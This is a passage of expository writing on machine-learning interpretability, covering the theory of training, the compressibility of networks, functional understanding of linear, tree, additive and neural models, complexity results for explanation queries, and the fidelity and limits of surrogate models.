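For a linear model, people do know where training ends up. The sum of squared errors, plotted against the parameters, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, as long as no input merely repeats information from the others. A search that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps will reach that point from any start. As Lipton says, this gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain automatically on new data.

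The error surface of a deep network is more complex than a simple bowl. Lipton wrote in 2016 that the search methods used to train such networks were powerful, but that people did not understand how these methods worked and could not guarantee in advance that they would succeed on a new problem.

Ten years later, theorists know considerably more. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey the field and argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging. They say training is hard to understand because it is complex, although researchers can record every weight at every step. They also acknowledge that understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

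Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly, such as the deep linear network, which has many layers but no nonlinear functions. It can compute only what a linear model computes, but its training is far more complicated because its weights multiply one another. Theorists can predict that, with suitable starting weights, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

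Another approach is to imagine networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Such a network trains in one of two ways, depending on the scale of its starting weights. In "lazy" training, each weight barely moves, and training is mathematically equivalent to fitting a linear model with fixed features. Theorists can then predict quite accurately how well the network will do on new data. In "rich" training, the network develops new internal features, as practical networks do, and the mathematics is much harder.

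Some results also apply to realistic networks. Suppose that near its lowest point the error is ½λx², where x is the distance from that point and λ is the curvature, a measure of how sharply the surface bends. A step of gradient descent, the basic downhill method, with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the curvature λ is greater than 2/η, the number in brackets is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate η of 0.1, this happens when the curvature is above 20. In experiments that use all the data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the *edge of stability*. It stops rising because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't fully explain why it rises in the first place in realistic networks.

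Engineers already use some of this knowledge. Scaling laws describe how a network's error on new data falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. Other results let engineers choose a learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. But no theory can reliably predict how steep a scaling law will be, and nobody knows why optimisers such as Adam and Muon train language models better than simpler methods.

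Deep learning now has some algorithmic transparency, though much less than linear models have. Theorists can mostly predict only averages over many weights or inputs. A company may be able to forecast a language model's overall error before training it, but it can't tell from that forecast which questions the model will get wrong, and two models with the same error can fail on different ones. Simon and colleagues accept this lack of detail. They want a theory that gives up detail for insight, and they expect it to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

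Knowing the training data can fill in some of the detail. In the pneumonia case, it explains why the model predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients, but only after someone had noticed the pattern. A researcher who knew only how the hospital had collected its records might never have thought to ask about asthma.

### Lillicrap and Kording's argument

Lillicrap and Kording think that the training recipe may be all that people can understand about a capable network. Their argument has three premises:

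1. People need a compact description of a thing to understand it in a meaningful way.
2. A network with broad abilities stores a great deal of information about the world that can't be compressed.
3. The code and the principles for training such a network are compact.

They conclude that people can understand the recipe, but perhaps not its product.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go unbeatably, and a player who had learned any small number of them would still have a lot to gain from the rest. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go. Ruling out half of them would be hardly any progress, because about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷ would remain.

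The number of possible games is weak evidence, though, because a short description can cover an enormous number of cases. Levesque's booklet on addition covers 10²⁰⁰ lists of numbers in a few pages. Better evidence is that people have tried for centuries to condense Go into instruction books, with little success.

### Does understanding need a compact description?

Lillicrap and Kording claim only that this has been true so far, and they allow that someone may yet find a way to reason about things that have no compact description. In a direct reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a network with 1,000 weights whose program has 10,000 lines. They argue that people would still understand the longer program better than the weights, because programmers understand code at every level, from single commands to the whole, and can say how a mistake in one place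 affects the rest.

Their example shows that the shorter of two descriptions isn't always easier to understand, but it doesn't show that people can do without a compact description. Nobody keeps 10,000 lines of code in mind at once. Programmers understand the code by dividing it into parts and briefly describing what each part does, which gives them a compact description at a higher level than individual lines.

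Nobody could list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure summarise what matters for many purposes. Lillicrap and Kording consider whether brains can be summarised in the same way and argue that they can't, for reasons that also apply to trained networks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no long record of their past, while each cell of a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. They add that a compact description could not perform the brain's tasks in domains where the world itself has no compact description.

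That last point sets a very high standard, because it requires a description good enough to build a working copy from. A person can understand a thing to some degree with much less, as Baumberger's account of degrees of understanding allows. The laws that Simon and colleagues survey are compact descriptions of networks and support correct predictions, even though nobody could use them to recognise a cat. But they predict only quantities such as the overall error, so they don't refute Lillicrap and Kording on how a particular network arrives at its answers, which is the question that matters most to users.

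### Does the network's knowledge resist compression?

Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. An adult knows that they are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a person or a network has to store them individually. People know similar facts about each of roughly 30,000 categories of objects. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks that recognise everyday photographs below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could make sense of the smaller versions either.

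This is convincing for miscellaneous facts, but a network may also contain general procedures. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that a network can reach the same level of error either by memorising its training data, which takes up a relatively large fraction of its weights, or by finding a general solution, which takes up few. So we can't tell from the number of weights how long a description of the network has to be. A network that had learned to add might be described by something like Levesque's booklet, however many weights it had.

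### How much does the recipe tell us?

Lillicrap and Kording value knowledge of the training code because it lets people change the training procedure and build new systems for other tasks. Ierusalem and Senin answer that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They add that when someone makes a mistake in a network's design, experts can't always say why it is a mistake or what it will affect. The open questions in the survey by Simon and colleagues support their view, since experts know what each line of the training code does but often don't know why the whole procedure works as well as it does.

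The recipe also includes the training data, which are not compact. Lillicrap and Kording grant that one could read every image label aloud to another person without giving them any grasp of the whole. But the data largely determine the resulting model. If the estate agency ran the same fitting procedure on sales from another town, it would get different coefficients. A person who knows only the code knows what these models have in common, but not what distinguishes one from another.

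### Knowing a library without reading the books

Even if a network contains millions of facts that can't be compressed, people might still understand how it is organised. A librarian who hasn't read the history books can find any of them if she knows that they are on the second floor, arranged by country and then by period. She can also say what readers would lose if that floor flooded. Similarly, a person might know how a language model finds and combines facts about balloons without knowing those facts.

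Lillicrap and Kording separate compact principles from incompressible data, but they place the principles in the training recipe. As with a library, the finished network may have compact principles of its own, and nothing in their argument rules this out. Knowing these principles wouldn't let anyone answer a question about balloons, and Lillicrap and Kording could object on that basis. But the same standard would require a person to memorise a library's contents in order to understand the library.

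The comparison is weak because librarians designed the catalogue, but nobody designed the way a network stores what it has learned. A network's facts may not be separate from the procedures that use them, and only research on actual networks can settle whether they are. Skill at Go is a harder case than facts about balloons. If strong play depends on a very large number of rules that all matter, someone who knew only the general organisation of a Go network could rarely predict its next move. Language models both recall separate facts and weigh many considerations at once, so people might come to understand how they recall facts in the librarian's way and still have no comparable understanding of how they weigh considerations.

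## Grasping the function a model computes

Functional understanding of a model is a grasp of its predictor function as a whole, which means knowing what the model does with every input it could receive. Räz calls a model functionally interpretable to the degree that people understand this function. Someone may want this understanding without being interested in the model's parts or training. The model's calculations matter only where they help people understand the function.

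The table with a million rows showed that grasping a function takes more than being able to look up every output. A person has to be able to say how the output changes when an input changes, or to foresee the function's general shape. Räz applies these two tests to four kinds of model that predict a number.

### Straight lines, regions and curves

A linear model with n inputs has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

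In a straight-line formula, the same change in an input always has the same effect on the output, which is true of no other kind of model. A person can therefore infer the whole function from its behaviour in one place, so three well-chosen houses are enough to work out the formula.

A regression tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one output for each region:

f(x) = c₁ · I(x ∈ R₁) + c₂ · I(x ∈ R₂) + … + cₘ · I(x ∈ Rₘ)

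The indicator I equals 1 if the input x lies in the region and 0 otherwise. The fitting procedure tries every input variable and every cut-off, keeps the split that fits the data best, and repeats this within each part. It then prunes the tree to keep it small. The estate agency's tree might price houses of up to 120 square metres at 210,000 euros with one bathroom and 260,000 with more, and all larger houses at 370,000. A person can't work out the other two prices from the first, so she has to learn how the tree divides up the houses and the price for each region.

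Räz concludes that people grasp linear models and trees in two different ways. Linear functions are continuous and trees generally aren't, so he doubts that any simple mathematical property makes a function easy to grasp. Only constant functions belong to both families.

Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, combine features of both. Their building blocks are functions such as max(0, X − t), which stay at zero up to t and then rise in a straight line, and their mirror images. The bend in the house formula is one of these blocks, with t at 120. MARS can also multiply blocks together, for example by adding this term to the bent formula:

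\+ 100 × max(0, area − 120) × max(0, bathrooms − 2)

A third bathroom still adds 15,000 euros to the price of a house of 100 square metres, but it now adds 18,000 at 150 square metres. Its effect depends on the area, which statisticians call an interaction. To make such a model readable, they collect the terms according to which inputs they contain:

f(X) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

The first sum contains the inputs that act alone, the second contains the pairs that interact, and so on. A reader can plot the effect of each input as a curve and of each pair as a surface. The fitting procedure adds the most useful terms first and later removes the least useful ones, using a complexity penalty that grows with the number of terms and bends. Räz notes that no theory determines how heavily to penalise each, so the choice is practical.

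Generalised additive models, or GAMs, leave out interactions altogether but allow a curve of almost any smooth shape for each input:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

One way to fit additive models is to adjust one input's curve at a time while holding the others fixed, repeating until the curves barely change. Since no input alters the effect of another, a person can study each curve separately. The curves may be harder to describe than the straight pieces of MARS, and the basic procedure keeps every input, including those that hardly matter.

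Räz finds four things that make a function harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions. He doesn't combine them into one score, because they can conflict. Even a small decision tree can contain interactions among several inputs, yet people can follow it because each interaction is only a sequence of yes-or-no questions. All four make deep networks hard to grasp. Räz expects that people will need to combine several methods to grasp what such networks compute, and he doesn't claim to have those methods.

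In all four of his cases, people grasp the function through a formula or a diagram. A neural network could give the same prices as the straight-line formula, but someone who had only its weights might never notice that the prices follow straight lines. Functional understanding therefore depends on finding a manageable description of the function, which need not be the one the program uses.

### What additivity saves

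Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no inputs. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and an arbitrary function can give each one a different output, so a complete description may need 1,024 numbers. An additive model needs 11, one for the output when every input is "no" and one for the effect of changing each input to "yes". Allowing pairs of inputs to interact adds 45 numbers, one for each pair, for a total of 56.

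A person who knows that the model is additive also needs fewer trials. She can find all 11 numbers by trying the input with no "yes" and the ten inputs with a single "yes". Without that knowledge, she could try 1,023 inputs and still be wrong about the last one.

The loan model that Chromik and colleagues showed participants used seven facts about each applicant, which allowed 384 possible applicants. An additive model with the same seven facts would need only 11 numbers (1 + 5 + 2 + 3). The actual model wasn't additive, so participants who learned the effect of a fact for one applicant couldn't assume it would have the same effect for the next.

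### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data showed this pattern because asthmatic patients had received intensive care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps involving pregnant women. They chose logistic regression for real patients, a model whose weights they could read and change.

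In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with a GAM that also allowed some pairs of inputs to interact. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The model has 56 terms, one for each fact and ten for pairs. The usual measure of accuracy here is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. This model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest.

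The researchers could draw every term as a chart. The asthma chart showed the old pattern of lower predicted risk, and so did the charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate chart led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever recorded the data had entered all normal rates as 0. Predicted risk was flat up to age 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86.

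A local explanation of one asthmatic patient's prediction could also have revealed that asthma lowered it, but somebody would have had to pick an asthmatic patient and then check whether the same was true of others. The chart shows asthma's own contribution for all patients at once. Doctors can also correct that contribution by setting the term to zero or redrawing it. Setting it to zero may not be enough, since asthmatic patients who stay at home are in more danger than others, and the model could have learned part of the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing.

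The terms add up to a score, which the model converts into a probability. When a term adds one point to the score, its effect on the probability depends on what the other terms add up to. An increase from −3 to −2 raises the predicted risk of death from about 5% to 12%, while an increase from −1 to 0 raises it from 27% to 50%. Someone who reads the charts as percentages will misjudge the risk for many patients, even though the charts are correct.

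Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the lower predicted risk is accurate for that purpose.

Caruana and colleagues also trained a model of the same kind to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and they didn't try to show all of it. They discussed three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most. They maintain that people can understand this model as a whole as well as patient by patient, but the three patients support only the claim about individual patients. Additivity lets people examine a model one term at a time, but it doesn't limit the number of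 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each term's chart would need 74 hours to see them all, and would then have to remember them.

### The factorial and the digit classifier

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from an opaque model. To support this, she compares two ways a program can compute a factorial, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It can keep a running product, or it can work down to 1 before multiplying. Sullivan calls a scientist's ignorance of which method the program uses an *implementation black box*, and considers it harmless as long as the program computes the right function.

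Her second example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin lie on a board. A coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. A person can learn from this how mild preferences could divide a town without following individual coins or knowing whether a computer or a person moved them. When Schelling published the model, there was no evidence that such preferences do divide real towns, which is an example of link uncertainty.

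Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she regards as equally opaque. One predicts diseases from medical records, one identifies melanoma in photographs, and one predicts people's sexual orientation from pictures on dating sites. The melanoma network can help doctors understand their subject because they already know a good deal about how a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The third network can't explain the origins of sexual orientation, because it partly picks up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. Since the opacity is the same, she attributes the difference to link uncertainty.

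She accepts that people who know only which inputs go with which outputs will understand little, unless they already know the function, as they do with factorials. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than this, because their developers know how they trained and tested the networks and can check which parts of an image influenced an output.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reject the comparison with factorials. They consider a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. A short rule determines the factorial of every number, but nobody has a rule like that for recognizing digits. People know the correct answers for some 70,000 labelled images. They also don't know the function that the network computes, and sometimes can't foresee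 how a slight change to an image will affect the network's output. Most of the 10²³⁶ images look nothing like digits, but the set of those that do is far too large to label and would be hard to define.

Schelling's model also differs from a network because he chose its rules and could reason about them before running it, whereas a network acquires its rules in training. Räz and Beisbart add that Sullivan's three cases may show that link uncertainty matters without showing that opacity doesn't. This objection seems right, because comparing three equally opaque networks can't show what difference opacity makes.

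Räz and Beisbart's verdict on Sullivan's main claim depends on what "understanding" means. They find that the networks in her examples predict accurately, show how something might be possible, and suggest what to investigate next. They agree that this can amount to some objectual understanding, for which correlations and classifications may be enough. On this weak reading, scientists can understand melanoma better with a network they don't understand, and Sullivan's claim is plausible but not very informative.

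On a strong reading, scientists need explanatory understanding, which requires something close to the true explanation of the disease. They must then know whether the network succeeds for the right reasons. Räz and Beisbart cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of training images and found that networks could still learn them. The networks must have memorised the images, because there was no pattern to find. Networks of the same kind do well on new images when trained with correct labels, and existing theory couldn't explain the difference. A scientist who doesn't know what a network has learned can't rule out that it relies on an accident of the data, as the pneumonia models relied on intensive care.

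Sullivan could answer that relying on an accident of the data is just another case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, teaches us about the network itself, so the two kinds of ignorance can't be neatly separated. The pneumonia case partly supports both views. The researchers needed a fact about hospitals, as Sullivan would expect, but they knew which fact to look for because they could see how the model treated asthma. With an opaque network, they would have lacked the same fact without knowing to look for it, which favours Räz and Beisbart on the strong reading.

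### Questions about a function that are hard to compute

Even a person who has a model's complete formula may be unable to answer simple questions about the function it computes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

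Suppose a lender gives an applicant 15 points for a steady job, 9 for owning a home, 6 for savings, 3 for being an existing customer and 1 for having a landline, and approves anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant with everything except an existing account has 31 points. Barceló and colleagues study four questions, or "queries", that one could ask here:

- *Minimum change*: what is the smallest number of facts that would have to be different to reverse the decision? The answer is one, because without the job she would have 16 points.
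- *Checking a sufficient reason*: do certain facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? Her job and savings do, with 21 points.
- *Minimum sufficient reason*: how few facts can guarantee it? Two can, since no single fact is worth 20 points.
- *Counting completions*: if only some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? For people with a job, it is 12 out of 16.

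These queries start from one applicant or from a partial description of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) adds versions that cover all inputs. A set of features is *globally sufficient* if their values always determine the output. A feature is *globally redundant* if it never affects the output.

In the example, the job, the home and the savings are globally sufficient, because the lender approves exactly those applicants who have a job and also have a home or savings. An applicant with a job but no home or savings gets at most 19 points, and so does an applicant without a job. The other two facts are therefore redundant, although both carry points, and a reader could know all five numbers without noticing this. Both facts would matter if the lender lowered the cut-off to 19.

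Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

- *P* contains problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- *NP* contains problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. To prove that one change would reverse a decision, it is enough to produce the changed input.
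- *coNP* is the same for "no". A single counterexample proves that a set of facts isn't sufficient.
- *Σ₂ᵖ* contains problems where a "yes" has a short proof, but checking the proof may itself be as hard as a problem in coNP.
- *#P* contains problems of counting solutions, such as the number of combinations that lead to approval.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. No known method is always fast for the complete problems of the last four classes, and most researchers believe none exists. The table combines both papers' results. The linear models have a cut-off, like the lender's. The results for trees also cover a somewhat broader family of diagrams.

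| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change, one input | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set, one input | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient set, all inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set, one input | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set, all inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
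| Finding a redundant input, all inputs | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions, one input or all | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear model, finding the smallest sufficient set for one applicant is easy. A program ranks the facts by how much they support the decision and takes them from the top until the remaining facts can't change the decision. To cover all applicants, it has to check whether any combination of points falls so close below the cut-off that a small extra amount would change the decision. With five facts there are 32 combinations to check, but with 60 there are more than 10¹⁸, and no known shortcut always works.

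In trees, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find for the whole function than for a single input. One input can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets (sets from which no feature can be removed), and a program may have to search through them for the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that the function as a whole has only one minimal sufficient set, so a program can start with all the features and discard the unneeded ones in any order. This helps with networks too, although checking whether a feature can be discarded remains hard. But global questions about networks aren't always easier. A program can quickly check whether changing one feature would reverse the output for a particular input by running the network again, but checking whether this holds for every input is coNP-complete.

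Questions about additive models can also be hard to answer. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that finding redundant inputs is coNP-complete for GAMs with a cut-off if each input has a fixed list of possible values. If the inputs vary continuously and the curves are smooth, the problem is in P, because an input is then redundant only if its curve is zero everywhere. A landline can be worth a point in the lender's model and never change a decision only because the totals from the other inputs come in jumps. The house formula has no cut-off, so every nonzero coefficient affects some price. Räz discusses only models without a cut-off, which makes linear functions look easier to grasp than they are when a lender uses them to make yes-or-no decisions.

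### Is what is hard for computers also hard for people?

Barceló and colleagues tested the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Their results mostly support it, since in every row of the table the query is at least as hard for networks as for the other two. Under a further technical assumption, they also found that the minimum-change query is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. But they could not rank trees against linear models, because each is easier for some queries. They say that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and that theirs is not meant to be final.

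Experiments with people offer little support for treating the two kinds of difficulty as the same. Slack and colleagues asked people to work out a model's output before and after a small change to the input. These tasks are in P for every model in the table, so the complexity classes can't explain why people did much better with trees than with networks.

One reason is that complexity classes describe how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, rather than how much work a particular model takes. To check a globally sufficient set for a tree, a program can compare pairs of end points. The balanced tree with a million questions has about 550 billion such pairs. The problem is in P and a computer can solve it, but a person comparing one pair a second would need more than 17,000 years. Finding redundant inputs is coNP-complete for the class of models that includes the lender's, yet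 a patient reader can find both of the redundant inputs in the lender's model in a few minutes.

An answer can also be easy to compute but not very informative. The globally sufficient set for the house formula consists of area and bathrooms, which doesn't show the direction or size of either effect. The same query on the pneumonia model could confirm that asthma matters, but not that it lowers the predicted risk, which doctors learned from a chart.

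The complexity results do limit people who have computers to help them. Functional understanding has to mean being able to answer some questions about a function, perhaps approximately. If it required answering every question, nobody could count on having it for large networks, or even for large linear models with a cut-off. Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that finding sets of facts that are only *probably* sufficient is also hard for networks and for combinations of trees.

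Counting is easier to approximate, at least for common behaviour. A person who runs any model on 10,000 random inputs can usually estimate the share of "yes" outputs to within one percentage point. But if a network gives a dangerous output for one input in a billion, the sample will almost certainly miss it. Barceló and colleagues show that, for linear models, a program can efficiently estimate even very small shares to within a chosen percentage of the true value. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always do this for neural networks.

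## Understanding a model through a simpler substitute

When a model is too complicated to understand directly, people can study a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs. A *global* surrogate model approximates the original across all the inputs people expect it to receive. A *local* surrogate approximates it only near a single input, as LIME's linear models do.

### Making a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

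Suppose a lender uses a large neural network to decide on loans, and an auditor wants to know how the network treats applicants. She runs the network on the records of several thousand past applicants and notes which loans it approves. She then fits a small decision tree in the usual way, but uses the network's decisions as labels instead of the applicants' actual repayments, so the tree also imitates the network's mistakes.

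Next she tries the tree on 10,000 applicants whose records she did not use for fitting. If it agrees with the network on 9,500 of them, its *fidelity* is 95%. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(S(x), M(x))]

M is the original model and S is the surrogate. For yes-or-no decisions, ℓ can be 0 when M and S agree and 1 when they disagree. E is the average over inputs x, weighted by how often they occur in the data.

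Fidelity differs from accuracy. If the network is right about 80% of applicants, a tree with 95% fidelity could be right about anywhere from 75% to 85% of them.

An average can also hide where the disagreements are. Suppose all 500 occur among the 1,000 applicants who are self-employed. The tree's fidelity is then 100% for everyone else but only 50% for the self-employed, which is no better than tossing a coin. The auditor can discover this by measuring fidelity separately for the self-employed, but only if she thinks to check that group. High fidelity can mean very little, too. If the network approves 95% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95%.

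### The case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". She argues that if a simple surrogate always matched the original model, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and users who don't know which cases those are can't trust the surrogate in any particular one. This is a strong objection to using a surrogate to explain a decision about one applicant, but a weaker objection to using it to get a general picture of the model.

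Rudin also objects that a surrogate can use different inputs from the model, even when their outputs match almost perfectly. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the linear model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

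Lakkaraju and Bastani examined the opposite error, in which the model uses race and the surrogate does not. They first proved that a surrogate can mislead people even with perfect fidelity. Their proof uses two inputs that are always equal. Similarly, if every house in the estate agency's records has as many bedrooms as bathrooms, a model that uses only bathrooms and a surrogate that uses only bedrooms can agree on every house. Fidelity is perfect because it covers only the inputs that occur in the data. If an owner turned a bedroom into a bathroom, the two models would disagree.

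They then tested whether surrogates mislead people in practice. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model from if-then rules that used race and gender but left out the jail terms and failures to appear, and fitted three surrogates to it. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

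| What students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

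Students who saw the third surrogate had a description that matched 98% of the model's decisions, so in one sense they knew a lot about its behaviour. But they could not predict what the model would do if only a defendant's race were different. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test requires people to infer what would happen if things were different, so by that test the students lacked the understanding that mattered most for their decision.

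Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified models of this kind to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers can use it safely because they know these limits. People who receive a simplified model of a network often don't know its limits, and the model may be "locally reliable but globally misleading". This criticism applies mainly to local surrogates, which people fit near one input and may then apply elsewhere. A global surrogate isn't fitted around one input, but it can be wrong wherever a small tree is too coarse to match the network.

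Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend that researchers also develop *contrastive* explanations, such as "if your income had been 3,000 euros higher, the lender would have approved the loan". A programmer can check such a statement exactly by running the model. But it describes the model's output for only one other input, so it does little to help a person understand the model as a whole.

### The case for surrogates

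Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates calculate differently from the models they imitate and sometimes give different outputs. He denies that this prevents them from providing understanding, because the same is true of many successful scientific models. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like this, and the van der Waals equation, which adds terms for these effects, is more accurate. Even so, students who learn the simpler law understand gases better than they did before.

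Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". In her 2004 paper *True Enough*, she argues that they help because they exemplify features they share with the facts, and so make those features accessible. In her 2017 book of the same name, she adds that scientists expect to replace their models only with better ones, not with "the unvarnished truth". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes a similar reply to Rudin, pointing out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth.

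Fleisher identifies three ways idealisations help people understand, and claims that LIME's models help in all three. Idealisations make a model simple enough to follow. They also "flag" what makes no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. Finally, they isolate one pattern from many. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, for example, biologists use a model that falsely assumes the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions let them concentrate on the long-term benefits of sharing. LIME similarly concentrates on small changes to an input, which are often the only changes a loan applicant can make.

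The comparison is weakest for flagging. Physicists know that the attraction between molecules matters little in a thin, warm gas, so they can safely leave it out. A fitting procedure, however, may leave out an input only because a correlated input predicts the model's outputs equally well. The law students seem to have taken the absence of race as a flag that race made no difference to the model, when in fact it did.

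Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also defends surrogates, but doubts that they are idealisations of the usual kinds. Physicists can often make an idealised theory more accurate by putting details back, but putting every detail back into a surrogate would only recreate the network. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Surrogates don't reliably do this, since equally good surrogates for the same network may use different inputs. Páez therefore regards surrogates as tools that provide understanding to the extent that they help people use the original model successfully. One of his examples is a small decision tree that imitates a random forest for predicting diabetes. A patient could use the tree to find out which changes in behaviour would lower the predicted risk.

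An auditor can test competing surrogates against the network itself. If two trees disagree about an applicant, she can run the network and see which is right. If they use different inputs, she can change one input at a time and see whether the network's output changes. Scientists who study bats or economies can rarely check their models so directly. Páez therefore overstates the difficulty in saying that there can be several equally good surrogates because no known "ground truth" decides between them.

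### When the defence holds

Fleisher would judge surrogates as scientists judge their own models, by how well they fit the evidence and what they successfully predict. He admits that many current methods may not meet this standard. For instance, LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important for the same output. He claims only that nothing in principle prevents surrogates from providing understanding.

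The examples suggest more specific conditions. The auditor needs to know the tree's fidelity for the kinds of applicant she wants to draw conclusions about. She also has to test the inputs the tree leaves out, by changing them in the original model while holding the others fixed. If the law students had been able to change a defendant's race in this way, they could have discovered that the model used it. As Mittelstadt and colleagues insist, anyone who relies on the surrogate must also know where it stops matching the model.

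For small houses, the rule "every square metre adds 2,000 euros" meets these conditions as a surrogate for the bent house formula. People who know the rule and its limit still don't know the steps the program uses to calculate its prices.

Some philosophers object that only the true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding, and that the false parts merely make it convenient. This disagreement matters less in practice, because on either view the auditor has to find out which parts of the tree are true of the network, and she can do that if she can run it. An applicant who receives only the finished tree has to trust somebody else's tests, and a dishonest lender could choose, from several faithful trees, the one that makes it look best.

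In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, six other students could explore different surrogates, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was too small to prove much, but the result fits the idea that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions.

### Surrogates for large models

A decision tree is understandable only if its inputs mean something to the reader, and Páez limits his account to models with such inputs. A language model's inputs are tokens, and a tree that tested whether the fourteenth token was "not" would explain very little. To build a readable surrogate, researchers have to choose a narrow task and define meaningful features for it. Arora and colleagues, for example, trained a linear model to imitate BERT only on hotel reviews, and its list of influential words helped people change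 BERT's outputs.

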